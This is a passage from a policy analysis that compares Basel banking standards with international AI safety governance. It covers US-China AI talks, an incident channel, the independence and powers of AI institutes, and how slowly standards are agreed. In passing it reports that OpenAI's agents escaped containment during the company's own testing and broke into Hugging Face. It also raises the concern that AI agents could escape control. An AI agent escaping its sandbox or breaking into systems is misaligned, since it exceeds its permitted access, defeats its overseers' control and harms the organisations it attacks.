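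If governments decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, the developers' home states have to agree before anyone releases one. Refusing to adopt Basel standards mostly harms the reputation of a country's own banks, but a country that lets its developers publish a dangerous model makes it available to everyone, and those developers may gain users because others hold back. The agreement would therefore have to include every state with a developer able to train such a model, and that group will grow if training keeps getting cheaper.

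## Rivalry between the United States and China

Any agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish would have to include China, the main rival of the United States. The two countries already work together on the Basel Committee. One explanation for this cooperation is depoliticization, which means handing a contested matter to technical officials to settle away from political bargaining.

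The idea is older than the Committee. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed that states unable to agree on large political questions should start with shared agencies for practical tasks, such as running railways and shipping. Applied to soft law, the argument goes like this:

1. Technical officials in different countries face the same problem.
2. Every country gains if they solve it together.
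3. The work gives away few secrets and has little military value.
4. Politicians therefore have no strong reason to interfere, and what the officials agree on survives quarrels between their governments.

If the premises are true, even hostile states should be able to cooperate, as long as the subject is dull enough.

### Rivals in the financial bodies

The Basel Committee's first decades are weak evidence for this, because its members were mostly allies. It began with officials from twelve countries. Nine belonged to NATO, Japan had a defence treaty with the United States, and Sweden and Switzerland were neutral. Spain, another NATO member, was the only country to join before 2009.

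China joined the international bodies that set financial standards because of the global financial crisis. In November 2008, G20 leaders called for the FSB's predecessor to admit large emerging economies and for other standard-setters to review their membership. Both the predecessor and the Basel Committee invited China the following March. By then China was the largest foreign holder of US government debt, so its officials had good reason to care about American banks. Technical officials could not have settled China's admission without heads of government.

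Since then the argument has held up fairly well. The United States and China have fought over tariffs since 2018 and over chips since 2022, but Chinese officials have kept their seats on the bodies that set financial standards. China put its version of the final Basel III package into force in January 2024, while American regulators were still arguing about theirs. In August 2024, the US Treasury and China's central bank exchanged lists of officials to call if a financial crisis broke out. The gains from financial standards were not always equal, as Oatley and Nabors argue about Japan in the 1980s, but capital ratios have no military use.

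Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a much harder test. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and in March the Bank for International Settlements suspended the central bank from all its services and meetings. The Basel Committee works from the same building, so in practice Russian officials could no longer take part in the Committee's work, although Russia is still one of its 28 jurisdictions.

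The Financial Action Task Force moved more slowly. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews and membership. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion began. Russia must still meet the standards and pay its dues, and it kept its place in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that applies the same standards. Ukraine also asked the Task Force to blacklist Russia, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree to this in 2023 or 2024.

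Denying Russia the Bank for International Settlements' banking services had a practical purpose, because Russia might have used them to get around sanctions. Excluding its officials from discussions about capital ratios was mainly a political response to the war. But Russia did not abandon the standards. Its central bank let banks run down their extra capital in 2022 and began gradually restoring the requirements in 2024. In finance, a government can find international standards useful at home even when it is excluded from the discussions about them.

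### One test result, two uses

Officials in Washington and Beijing both seem to worry that AI could be used to attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and that AI agents could escape control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that China's internet regulator recently called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control. The Chinese government has also sent officials to the country's AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

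Whether both sides gain depends on what they agree to do. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, both governments would benefit from a quick explanation. But if both promised to hold back their best models, each would gain by secretly breaking the promise. The Straits Times reported in November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, thinks American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

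The analogy with finance is weakest on secrecy. Suppose an American evaluator reports that a new model broke into a common type of power-station controller in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer can use the result to improve its safeguards, and power companies can fix the controllers. A Chinese officer who read the report would learn what American hackers could do with an unrestricted version of the model, and which American power stations were vulnerable until their controllers were fixed. If the report included the prompts that worked, the officer could try them on Chinese models too.

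Armies also want AI for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use it to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

Depoliticization could work for some evaluation tasks, such as comparing how institutes calculate margins of error. It is much less likely to work for results on an unreleased frontier model, which are far more sensitive and matter more for safety.

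### The Network without China

The Network's membership resembles that of the early Basel Committee. Six of its ten members are treaty allies of the United States, and a seventh, the EU, is made up mostly of such allies. The other three are the United States; Singapore, a close security partner; and Kenya, which the United States named a major non-NATO ally in 2024.

China has never been a member of the Network, and it isn't obvious who would represent it. A group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI institutes. But according to Delo, China has no specialised central authority for AI safety. Several ministries and agencies share supervision, and many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. This obstacle seems fairly minor, since several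 of the Network's members can't demand access either.

Asia Times reports that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but those talks did not become regular. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

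The first session took place in September, during trade talks, and China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American use of "SI" for "AI". Each side promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to meet again by November.

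Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working:

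- On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).
- On 16 November, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.
- After the leaders met again on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism, with its scope and operation unclear.

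Even a working channel might carry little information. Delo points out that neither US federal law nor the White House Accord requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected an American attack until OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and the White House might have known no more than Beijing did.

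This is some way from depoliticization. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who discussed the channel, also negotiate tariffs. AI institutes have no visible role, although Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Senior politicians can help get cooperation started, and the Basel Committee needed G20 leaders to bring China in. But putting them in charge also means that a trade dispute could easily interrupt the work on AI.

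### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It contains nothing about military operations, the dialogue or the incident channel. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", with no stated role for AI.

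The two accounts are compatible, since "human control" could cover military decisions. But VOA found no written statement that included the agreement Bessent described, and the United States had not published its own account of the meeting by 20 November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. So the only source for the military agreement is one American official, and China has neither confirmed it nor, apparently, denied it.

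The meaning of the understanding is also uncertain. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. If approving a whole operation is enough, both armies could probably keep doing what they already do, which is the kind of easy agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

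Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of global rules at the same summit, unless he meant that each country should write its own.

### Pax Silica

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which commits its signatories to protect the supply chains behind AI. The other nine signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to make technology supply chains more secure.

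According to VOA, the signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry needs. They also called for coordinated action against economic coercion. When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said it did not mean to isolate any country. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

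Pax Silica does not deal with model safety, so it does not compete with the Network. But six of the Network's ten members signed the declaration, and their governments may find it awkward to treat China as a smuggling risk in one group and invite it into the other. New American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips followed a day later.

### Allies only, or narrow deals with rivals

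On one view, rivalry will limit serious AI cooperation to allies. The Network excludes China, Pax Silica is partly aimed at keeping technology from it, and the most sensitive British and Canadian findings are shared through an intelligence alliance. Even an ally can be excluded, as the British institute briefly was. The Basel Committee admitted China only after 35 years, long after its members had agreed on how to measure capital. The AI institutes may also have to agree on their methods among allies first.

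The other view is that rivals can make narrow agreements without trusting each other. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of a nuclear accident that could lead to a detonation. In 1988, they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of launches. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

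In the nuclear cases, cooperation did not depend on depoliticizing the subject, which was highly secret and military. The two governments cooperated because neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack. An AI incident channel could work for the same reason. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that some experts see room for this sort of crisis management despite the mistrust.

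There are two reasons for caution, however. First, the notification agreements of 1971 and 1988 were legally binding, and each side had satellites that could detect a missile launch the other had failed to report, but no satellite can detect an AI agent escaping from a laboratory. Second, China has closed channels when relations were bad. In August 2022 it cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and these episodes suggest that a phone line alone won't create one.

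Several developments could help to decide between the two views.

| What to watch | Would favour "allies only" | Would favour narrow deals |
|---|---|---|
| The incident channel | It stays with trade negotiators and has no agreed definition of an incident | Each side names an office, and the two hold drills |
| An AI incident that affects the other country | The affected government learns of it from the press | The responsible government gives notice, even if this embarrasses one of its companies |
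| The next quarrel over chips or trade | One side suspends the AI talks | The talks continue on schedule |
| Testing methods | China and the Network publish separate, incompatible guidance | Chinese evaluators join a test of an open model |

A notification that embarrasses the government that sends it would be the most informative, because sharing only harmless news requires no sacrifice. Regular meetings would be weaker evidence. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions so that presidents don't have to settle every dispute.

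The evidence so far modestly supports the narrow view. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the new chip restrictions on 17 November, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI two days later. However, no notification is known to have been sent through the channel. Cooperation that depends on good relations between two leaders also may not outlast those relations.

Britain's G20 presidency will be another test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for an AI "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The pact would need American and Chinese consent, but one person familiar with the discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might go ahead with fewer countries. An earlier test comes on 10 January 2027, when the US–China trade truce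 is due to expire.

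## Independence, mandate and legal powers of AI institutes

Britain can propose an AI pact to the G20 in 2027, but a government's promise means little if its institutions cannot later carry it out. When the Federal Reserve agreed to the 1988 capital accord, it already had the legal power to set capital requirements for American banks, and nobody doubted that it would still exist when the accord took full effect four years later.

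Suppose an AI institute promises in 2027 to test every leading model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to share the results with partners abroad until 2030. The promise could fail if the institute lacks any of three things:

- Freedom from political instruction. A minister who wants to protect a national company could tell the institute to keep a bad result to itself.
- A mandate that outlasts a government. A new government could close the institute or give it different work.
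- Power to compel firms. A developer could refuse to hand over its model.

An organisation can have independence, a public mandate or legal powers without having the others. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is not controlled by any government, but it has no public mandate and developers can refuse to work with it. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model, but it answers to politicians.

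### Legal tests from central banking

Central banks are the usual model of independence. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so investors have reason to doubt the promise. They have less reason to doubt it if the government leaves rates to officials it cannot easily dismiss. A government that had promised to keep dangerous models off the market would be similarly tempted when a national company asked for an exception.

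In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a scoring system for central bank laws. They looked at who appoints and dismisses the governor, how long the governor serves, whether the governor may hold another government post, who has the last word on policy, and what objectives the law sets. EU law also requires governments to leave their central banks enough money to do their work. Four tests cover most of this:

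- Appointment and dismissal. Governors in the euro area serve for at least five years, and governments can remove them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence against him.
- Statutory objective. The EU treaties make price stability the central banks' main aim, so a finance minister cannot substitute another.
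- Budget. A government should not be able to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the bank's money.
- Freedom from instruction. The EU treaties forbid central bankers to take instructions from governments, and forbid governments to try to influence them.

Statutes can be misleading about how independent an institution is. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that the legal independence of central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better indicator.

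### Five institutes compared

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. The table applies the central bank tests to these three institutes, as well as to the Korean institute and the AI Office. The staff figures date from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a rough guide to staffing in late 2026.

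| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office | Japan AI Safety Institute | Korea AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision; part of a ministry | Government decision; part of the Commerce Department | Commission decision of 2024, with duties under the AI Act | Government decision; hosted by a public IT agency | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; hosted by a public research institute |
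| Appointment and dismissal of head | No statutory term or protection | No statutory term or protection | The Commission appoints and can reassign its director | No statutory term or protection | No protection in the AI Basic Act |
| Statutory objective | None | None | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | None of its own | Research and evaluation for AI safety |
| Freedom from instruction | None in law | None in law | None from the Commission | None in law | None in the AI Basic Act |
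| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million to set it up | No clear separate figure | Public funds, through its host |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | About a dozen (2024) | Over 125 (2025) | A few dozen (2025) | About 30 planned (2024) |
| Access to models | Agreement with developers | Agreement with developers | Law | Agreement with developers | Agreement; the ministry has some legal powers |

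None of the five institutes would meet the standard of an independent central bank. The AI Office comes closest on mandate and power, because the Commission cannot drop the Office's main duties unless the Parliament and Council change the AI Act. But the Office is an ordinary part of a Commission department, whereas the Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to be independent and impartial. The Commission is barred from taking instructions from national governments, but it also negotiates trade with the United States and could treat an American developer leniently to secure a deal. A panel of independent scientists can send the Office formal alerts about systemic risks, which makes it harder to ignore a danger quietly.

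South Korea's AI law provides for an institute to do research and evaluation, but gives the science ministry the powers to investigate companies and fine them. Developers of the largest models must tell the ministry how they manage risks. When the law took effect, the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but sets no penalties.

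The British institute has the most money. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it received £240 million from the government in 2025. However, a minister could redirect the institute without asking Parliament to change any law. Its website still described it as a research organisation within the science department when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November.

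The AI Security Institute also has close ties to the centre of government. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Dr Jade Leung, the institute's new Vice-Chair, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Under the tests for central bank independence, a second government post would count against a governor. But the institute can only advise, and such a post may help it get ministers to listen.

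### Access by agreement

An AI institute that lacks legal power can lose early access to models, as Britain's did when its access to American models was blocked. In a letter published in September 2026, the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

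In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make developers' agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later the government had done neither. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the government's October 2026 plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

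Only a company's home jurisdiction can reliably force it to hand over an unreleased model, so a British law would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it would have trouble forcing an American company to hand over an unreleased one against the wishes of the White House.

There is also an argument for leaving evaluators without powers, because companies may show more to people who cannot fine them. In American aviation, NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of near misses since 1976, partly because pilots were wary of telling the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away their licences. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If ministers gave it the power to punish developers, it might lose some of the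 goodwill it relies on for access.

But dependence on companies' goodwill can also affect an evaluator's judgement. Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts worried about the early institutes' impartiality because the institutes worked so closely with industry. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the previous one leniently. South Korea's arrangement may avoid both problems if the ministry uses its powers to secure access for the institute and leaves the testing to the institute.

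### Whether the work changed with the names

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Most of its existing work continued, including testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. The institute was still doing safety research, so the change was mostly in name, though people worried about biased algorithms lost an institute that might have worked on the problem.

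The American institute's mandate changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. However, it kept its voluntary agreements with American developers and wrote the draft guidance on automated tests that the Network used in 2026.

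The US centre for AI safety got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days, according to an Associated Press report published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

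The centre has also changed its name again. In September Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and by mid-October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither this renaming nor the previous one is likely to be why the centre stopped publishing, since it stopped before this one and more than a year after the previous one. An institute's name is generally a poor guide to its work. The Network called its own renaming a "re-focus", according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), but it had been comparing test methods from the start.

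A change in who directs the centre could matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources were anonymous, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions.

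Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Evaluators in the White House might have more influence over the president's decisions, but foreign partners would have less reason to believe what the centre tells them about an American company.

Congress could give the centre a firmer mandate. In June the House science committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). One congressman said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor, though the sponsor of the main package hoped for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with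 the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is still unclear what their work on AI will look like.

### The Federal Reserve in court

The Federal Reserve, which American reformers might want to copy, is itself fighting for its independence. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. Cook denies the allegations and says he wants to remove her because he disagrees with her about interest rates.

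On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, as PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) explains. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it made an exception for the Federal Reserve. It held by five votes to four that governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional and that Governor Lisa Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the allegations against her amount to cause.

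Trump tried again to remove Cook within weeks. In October he set up a committee of three of his own officials to consider the allegations, and it has scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December (Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026)). On 17 November Cook's lawyers said she would not attend because the committee seemed to have already decided, according to Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In early December she was still in office and her lawsuit was continuing.

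The rulings leave the Federal Reserve's independence in regulating bank capital uncertain. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the Court based the exception on a tradition of independence in monetary policy, and that several justices questioned how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection. Bank supervision looks much more like ordinary executive power than setting interest rates does. In February 2025, Trump had already ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations for White House review, exempting the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks.

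The *Slaughter* ruling probably prevents the United States from modelling an AI institute on a central bank. Congress could still give CAISSI a statutory objective, more money and the power to demand access to models. But if it created a separate agency for AI safety, the president could dismiss its head at will. The ruling does not directly cover lower-ranking officials, such as the head of a centre inside the Commerce Department, though Jones Day thinks it could be used to argue that the president can remove them too.

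### Bank supervisors who answer to ministers

Compliance with Basel standards does not seem to depend on bank supervisors being independent of politicians. Japan's Financial Services Agency works under a cabinet minister, and China's main bank regulator reports directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Both countries got the top grade in their first Basel peer reviews, in 2012 and 2013, and both have put the final Basel III package into force, Japan in March 2024 for its largest banks. Germany's finance ministry can give instructions to its supervisor, BaFin. Even in the United States, the Federal Reserve writes capital rules together with the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads a bureau of the Treasury. The president can dismiss the Comptroller after giving the Senate his reasons.

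The Federal Reserve, which is more independent than any of these, is late with the final Basel package. The EU has some of the most legally independent central banks in the world, but it got a poor grade for compliance in 2014 because legislators, not central bankers, write its capital rules. Independence from politicians therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting a Basel standard. It might even hinder adoption if the minister supports the standard more strongly than the supervisor does.

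These supervisors do have a lasting mandate and legal power over banks. A new finance minister in Tokyo or Berlin inherits a supervisor with a statute, thousands of pages of rules and the right to inspect any bank. A government that wants others to believe its promises on AI should therefore probably give its institute a statute and a right of access before it tries to protect the institute's head from dismissal.

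Independence matters more when an institute reports test results than when it writes rules. Foreign regulators can read Japan's capital rules themselves, so it matters little to them whether a minister was involved in the drafting. But they usually cannot repeat another institute's test of an unreleased model. If the American centre told its partners that a new American model was safe, those partners would want to know whether anyone at the White House had changed the report.

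### The democratic objection

Independence is easier to defend for a body that controls inflation than for one that judges the dangers of AI. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should insulate a body from politics only if the public's preferences are settled, outsiders can monitor whether the body meets its goal, and the body does not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

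Inflation roughly meets these conditions because most people want it low and statisticians publish the rate every month. AI risk does not, because researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and no published figure could show that an institute had prevented one. Officials who hold back a model that might help hackers may also delay medical research or cost a company billions. Voters can reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worth it, but they cannot vote the officials out.

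A statute can answer part of this objection by separating the finding from the decision. Britain does this with the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. The law gives it complete discretion over its forecasts, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. But the chancellor still decides on taxes and spending. Similarly, Parliament could list the dangers an AI institute must test for and require it to report to ministers and to a committee. Ministers would decide whether to restrict a model and have to give reasons if they ignored a bad result.

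The power to compel firms also has a democratic justification. Narayan said in October that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, "neither can the people that it represents". Without a legal right of access, a British institute can see only what companies and foreign governments allow, and British voters cannot remove them.

Parliamentary oversight would still leave the experts considerable discretion. Legislators could order an institute to report any model that gives a novice "substantial" help with a biological weapon, but the evaluators would have to decide what counts as substantial. A committee also cannot question them in public about results that would help an attacker. In Britain, a committee of MPs and peers examines the intelligence agencies in private, and a similar arrangement could work for the most sensitive tests. The institute could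 publish its verdict on each model and a general account of its method, while the committee checked the evidence.

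## How long consensus standards take

An AI institute with a statute and a right of access would still need an agreed standard to hold developers to. The Basel Committee has often taken years to agree on a standard, and legislators and banks have then needed several more to put it into effect. AI models can change a great deal in that time.

The delay has three parts: the time to agree on a text, the time to write it into national rules, and the time until firms apply it in full. The table shows the dates the Basel Committee set, mostly as given in its official history. Many members were later than these dates.

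| Standard | First proposal | Agreed text | First start date | Full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 accord | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1990, at 7.25 percent | End of 1992, at 8 percent |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006 | End of 2007, for the most advanced methods |
| First Basel III package | December 2009 | December 2010 | January 2013 | January 2019 |
| Final Basel III package | December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2022, later moved to January 2023 | January 2027, later moved to January 2028 |

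### What fills the years

Before the Basel Committee agrees on a capital standard, it asks banks to calculate how the draft would affect them. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries took part in one such study for Basel II. The Committee also published three consultation papers on Basel II, in 1999, 2001 and 2003 (*The Global Implementation of Basel II*). Even minor changes need a comment period of months. The Basel Committee (2025) allowed three months for comments on a machine-readable format for figures that banks already publish.

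Because the Committee decides by consensus, a few members can delay a decision. In March 2016 it proposed setting the output floor somewhere between 60 and 90 percent. Governors postponed a meeting planned for January 2017 because members still disagreed about the package, and they didn't settle on 72.5 percent until December 2017. The Committee has been faster when powerful members had already agreed on the main points, as the United States and Britain had before 1988. It has also been faster during a crisis, as with the first Basel III package, which took about a year.

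National rule-making then starts almost from the beginning. The European Commission took nearly four years to propose legislation on the 2017 package, partly because of the pandemic, and the Parliament and governments took more than two and a half years to agree on it. American agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments, even if they have already accepted the text in Basel. The American Banker opinion piece *New Basel capital plan deal violates the Administrative Procedure Act* argued that this duty conflicts with the Committee's warning not to use national implementation to reopen its decisions. The complaint has some merit, but other countries would have little reason to negotiate with an agency that reopened every decision at home.

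Industry can also ask for more time. On the day governors endorsed the final Basel III package, the Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2017), which represents large financial firms, called for another impact assessment, pointing out that much had changed since the first study. The slow negotiations had therefore created a reason for more analysis.

The last stage is deliberately slow, because a bank that has to raise its capital ratio quickly may cut lending instead of finding new capital. The Committee therefore planned to start the output floor at 50 percent and raise it over five years. For the most advanced methods in Basel II, it allowed banks an extra year to calculate their capital under both the old and new rules, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) press release *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004).

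Banks sometimes comply before a deadline. By mid-2015, all the large international banks that the Committee monitored already met the main capital requirement due in 2019. A standard can therefore change conduct before its start date, and an AI developer that expected a new rule might also adapt early.

Still, slow standards can be out of date when they arrive. The 2004 press release acknowledged that the 1988 rules had not kept pace with risk management at banks. That year Jaime Caruana, the Committee's chairman, promised in American Banker's *D.C. Speaks* that the next revision would not take years. The Committee strengthened the treatment of complex securities in July 2009, after the financial crisis had exposed the weakness.

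### Fifteen doublings

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, gives a rough idea of how much AI could change during a Basel timetable. METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates, including one by the British institute in May 2026, put the doubling time at about four months.

The final Basel III text dates from December 2017 and had a revised start date of January 2023, which BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) confirms. That is about five years, or 60 months:

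- At four months per doubling, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 doublings, an increase of about 33,000 times.
- At seven months per doubling, 60 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6 doublings, an increase of about 380 times.

Suppose that models can complete one-minute tasks when negotiators agree on a text. By the start date, they could complete tasks that take a little over six hours at the slower rate, or nearly 14 working weeks at the faster one. Counting from the first proposal in December 2014 would add three years, or about five more doublings at the slower rate and nine at the faster one.

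This arithmetic shows the scale of the mismatch but is not a forecast. Either trend could speed up or stop, and measurements of recent models are unreliable, as METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Also, a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it regulates. Suppose governments had banned the release of any model that solved more than half of a particular set of hacking problems. Once every leading model solved 90 percent of them, regulators would have to either block all of those models or ignore the rule. A rule requiring an independent evaluator to test each model's hacking ability with current tests would still make sense several generations later.

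Rules about process also become outdated, though more slowly than rules about scores. A rule based on the 2023 promise to allow testing of models before release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests.

### AI timetables so far

The Seoul commitments gave companies almost nine months to publish safety frameworks, which is about two doublings at the faster rate and just over one at the slower. The deadline could be this short because each company wrote its own framework, so the sixteen companies did not have to agree on a common one and no legislature had to approve it. Even so, several companies missed the deadline.

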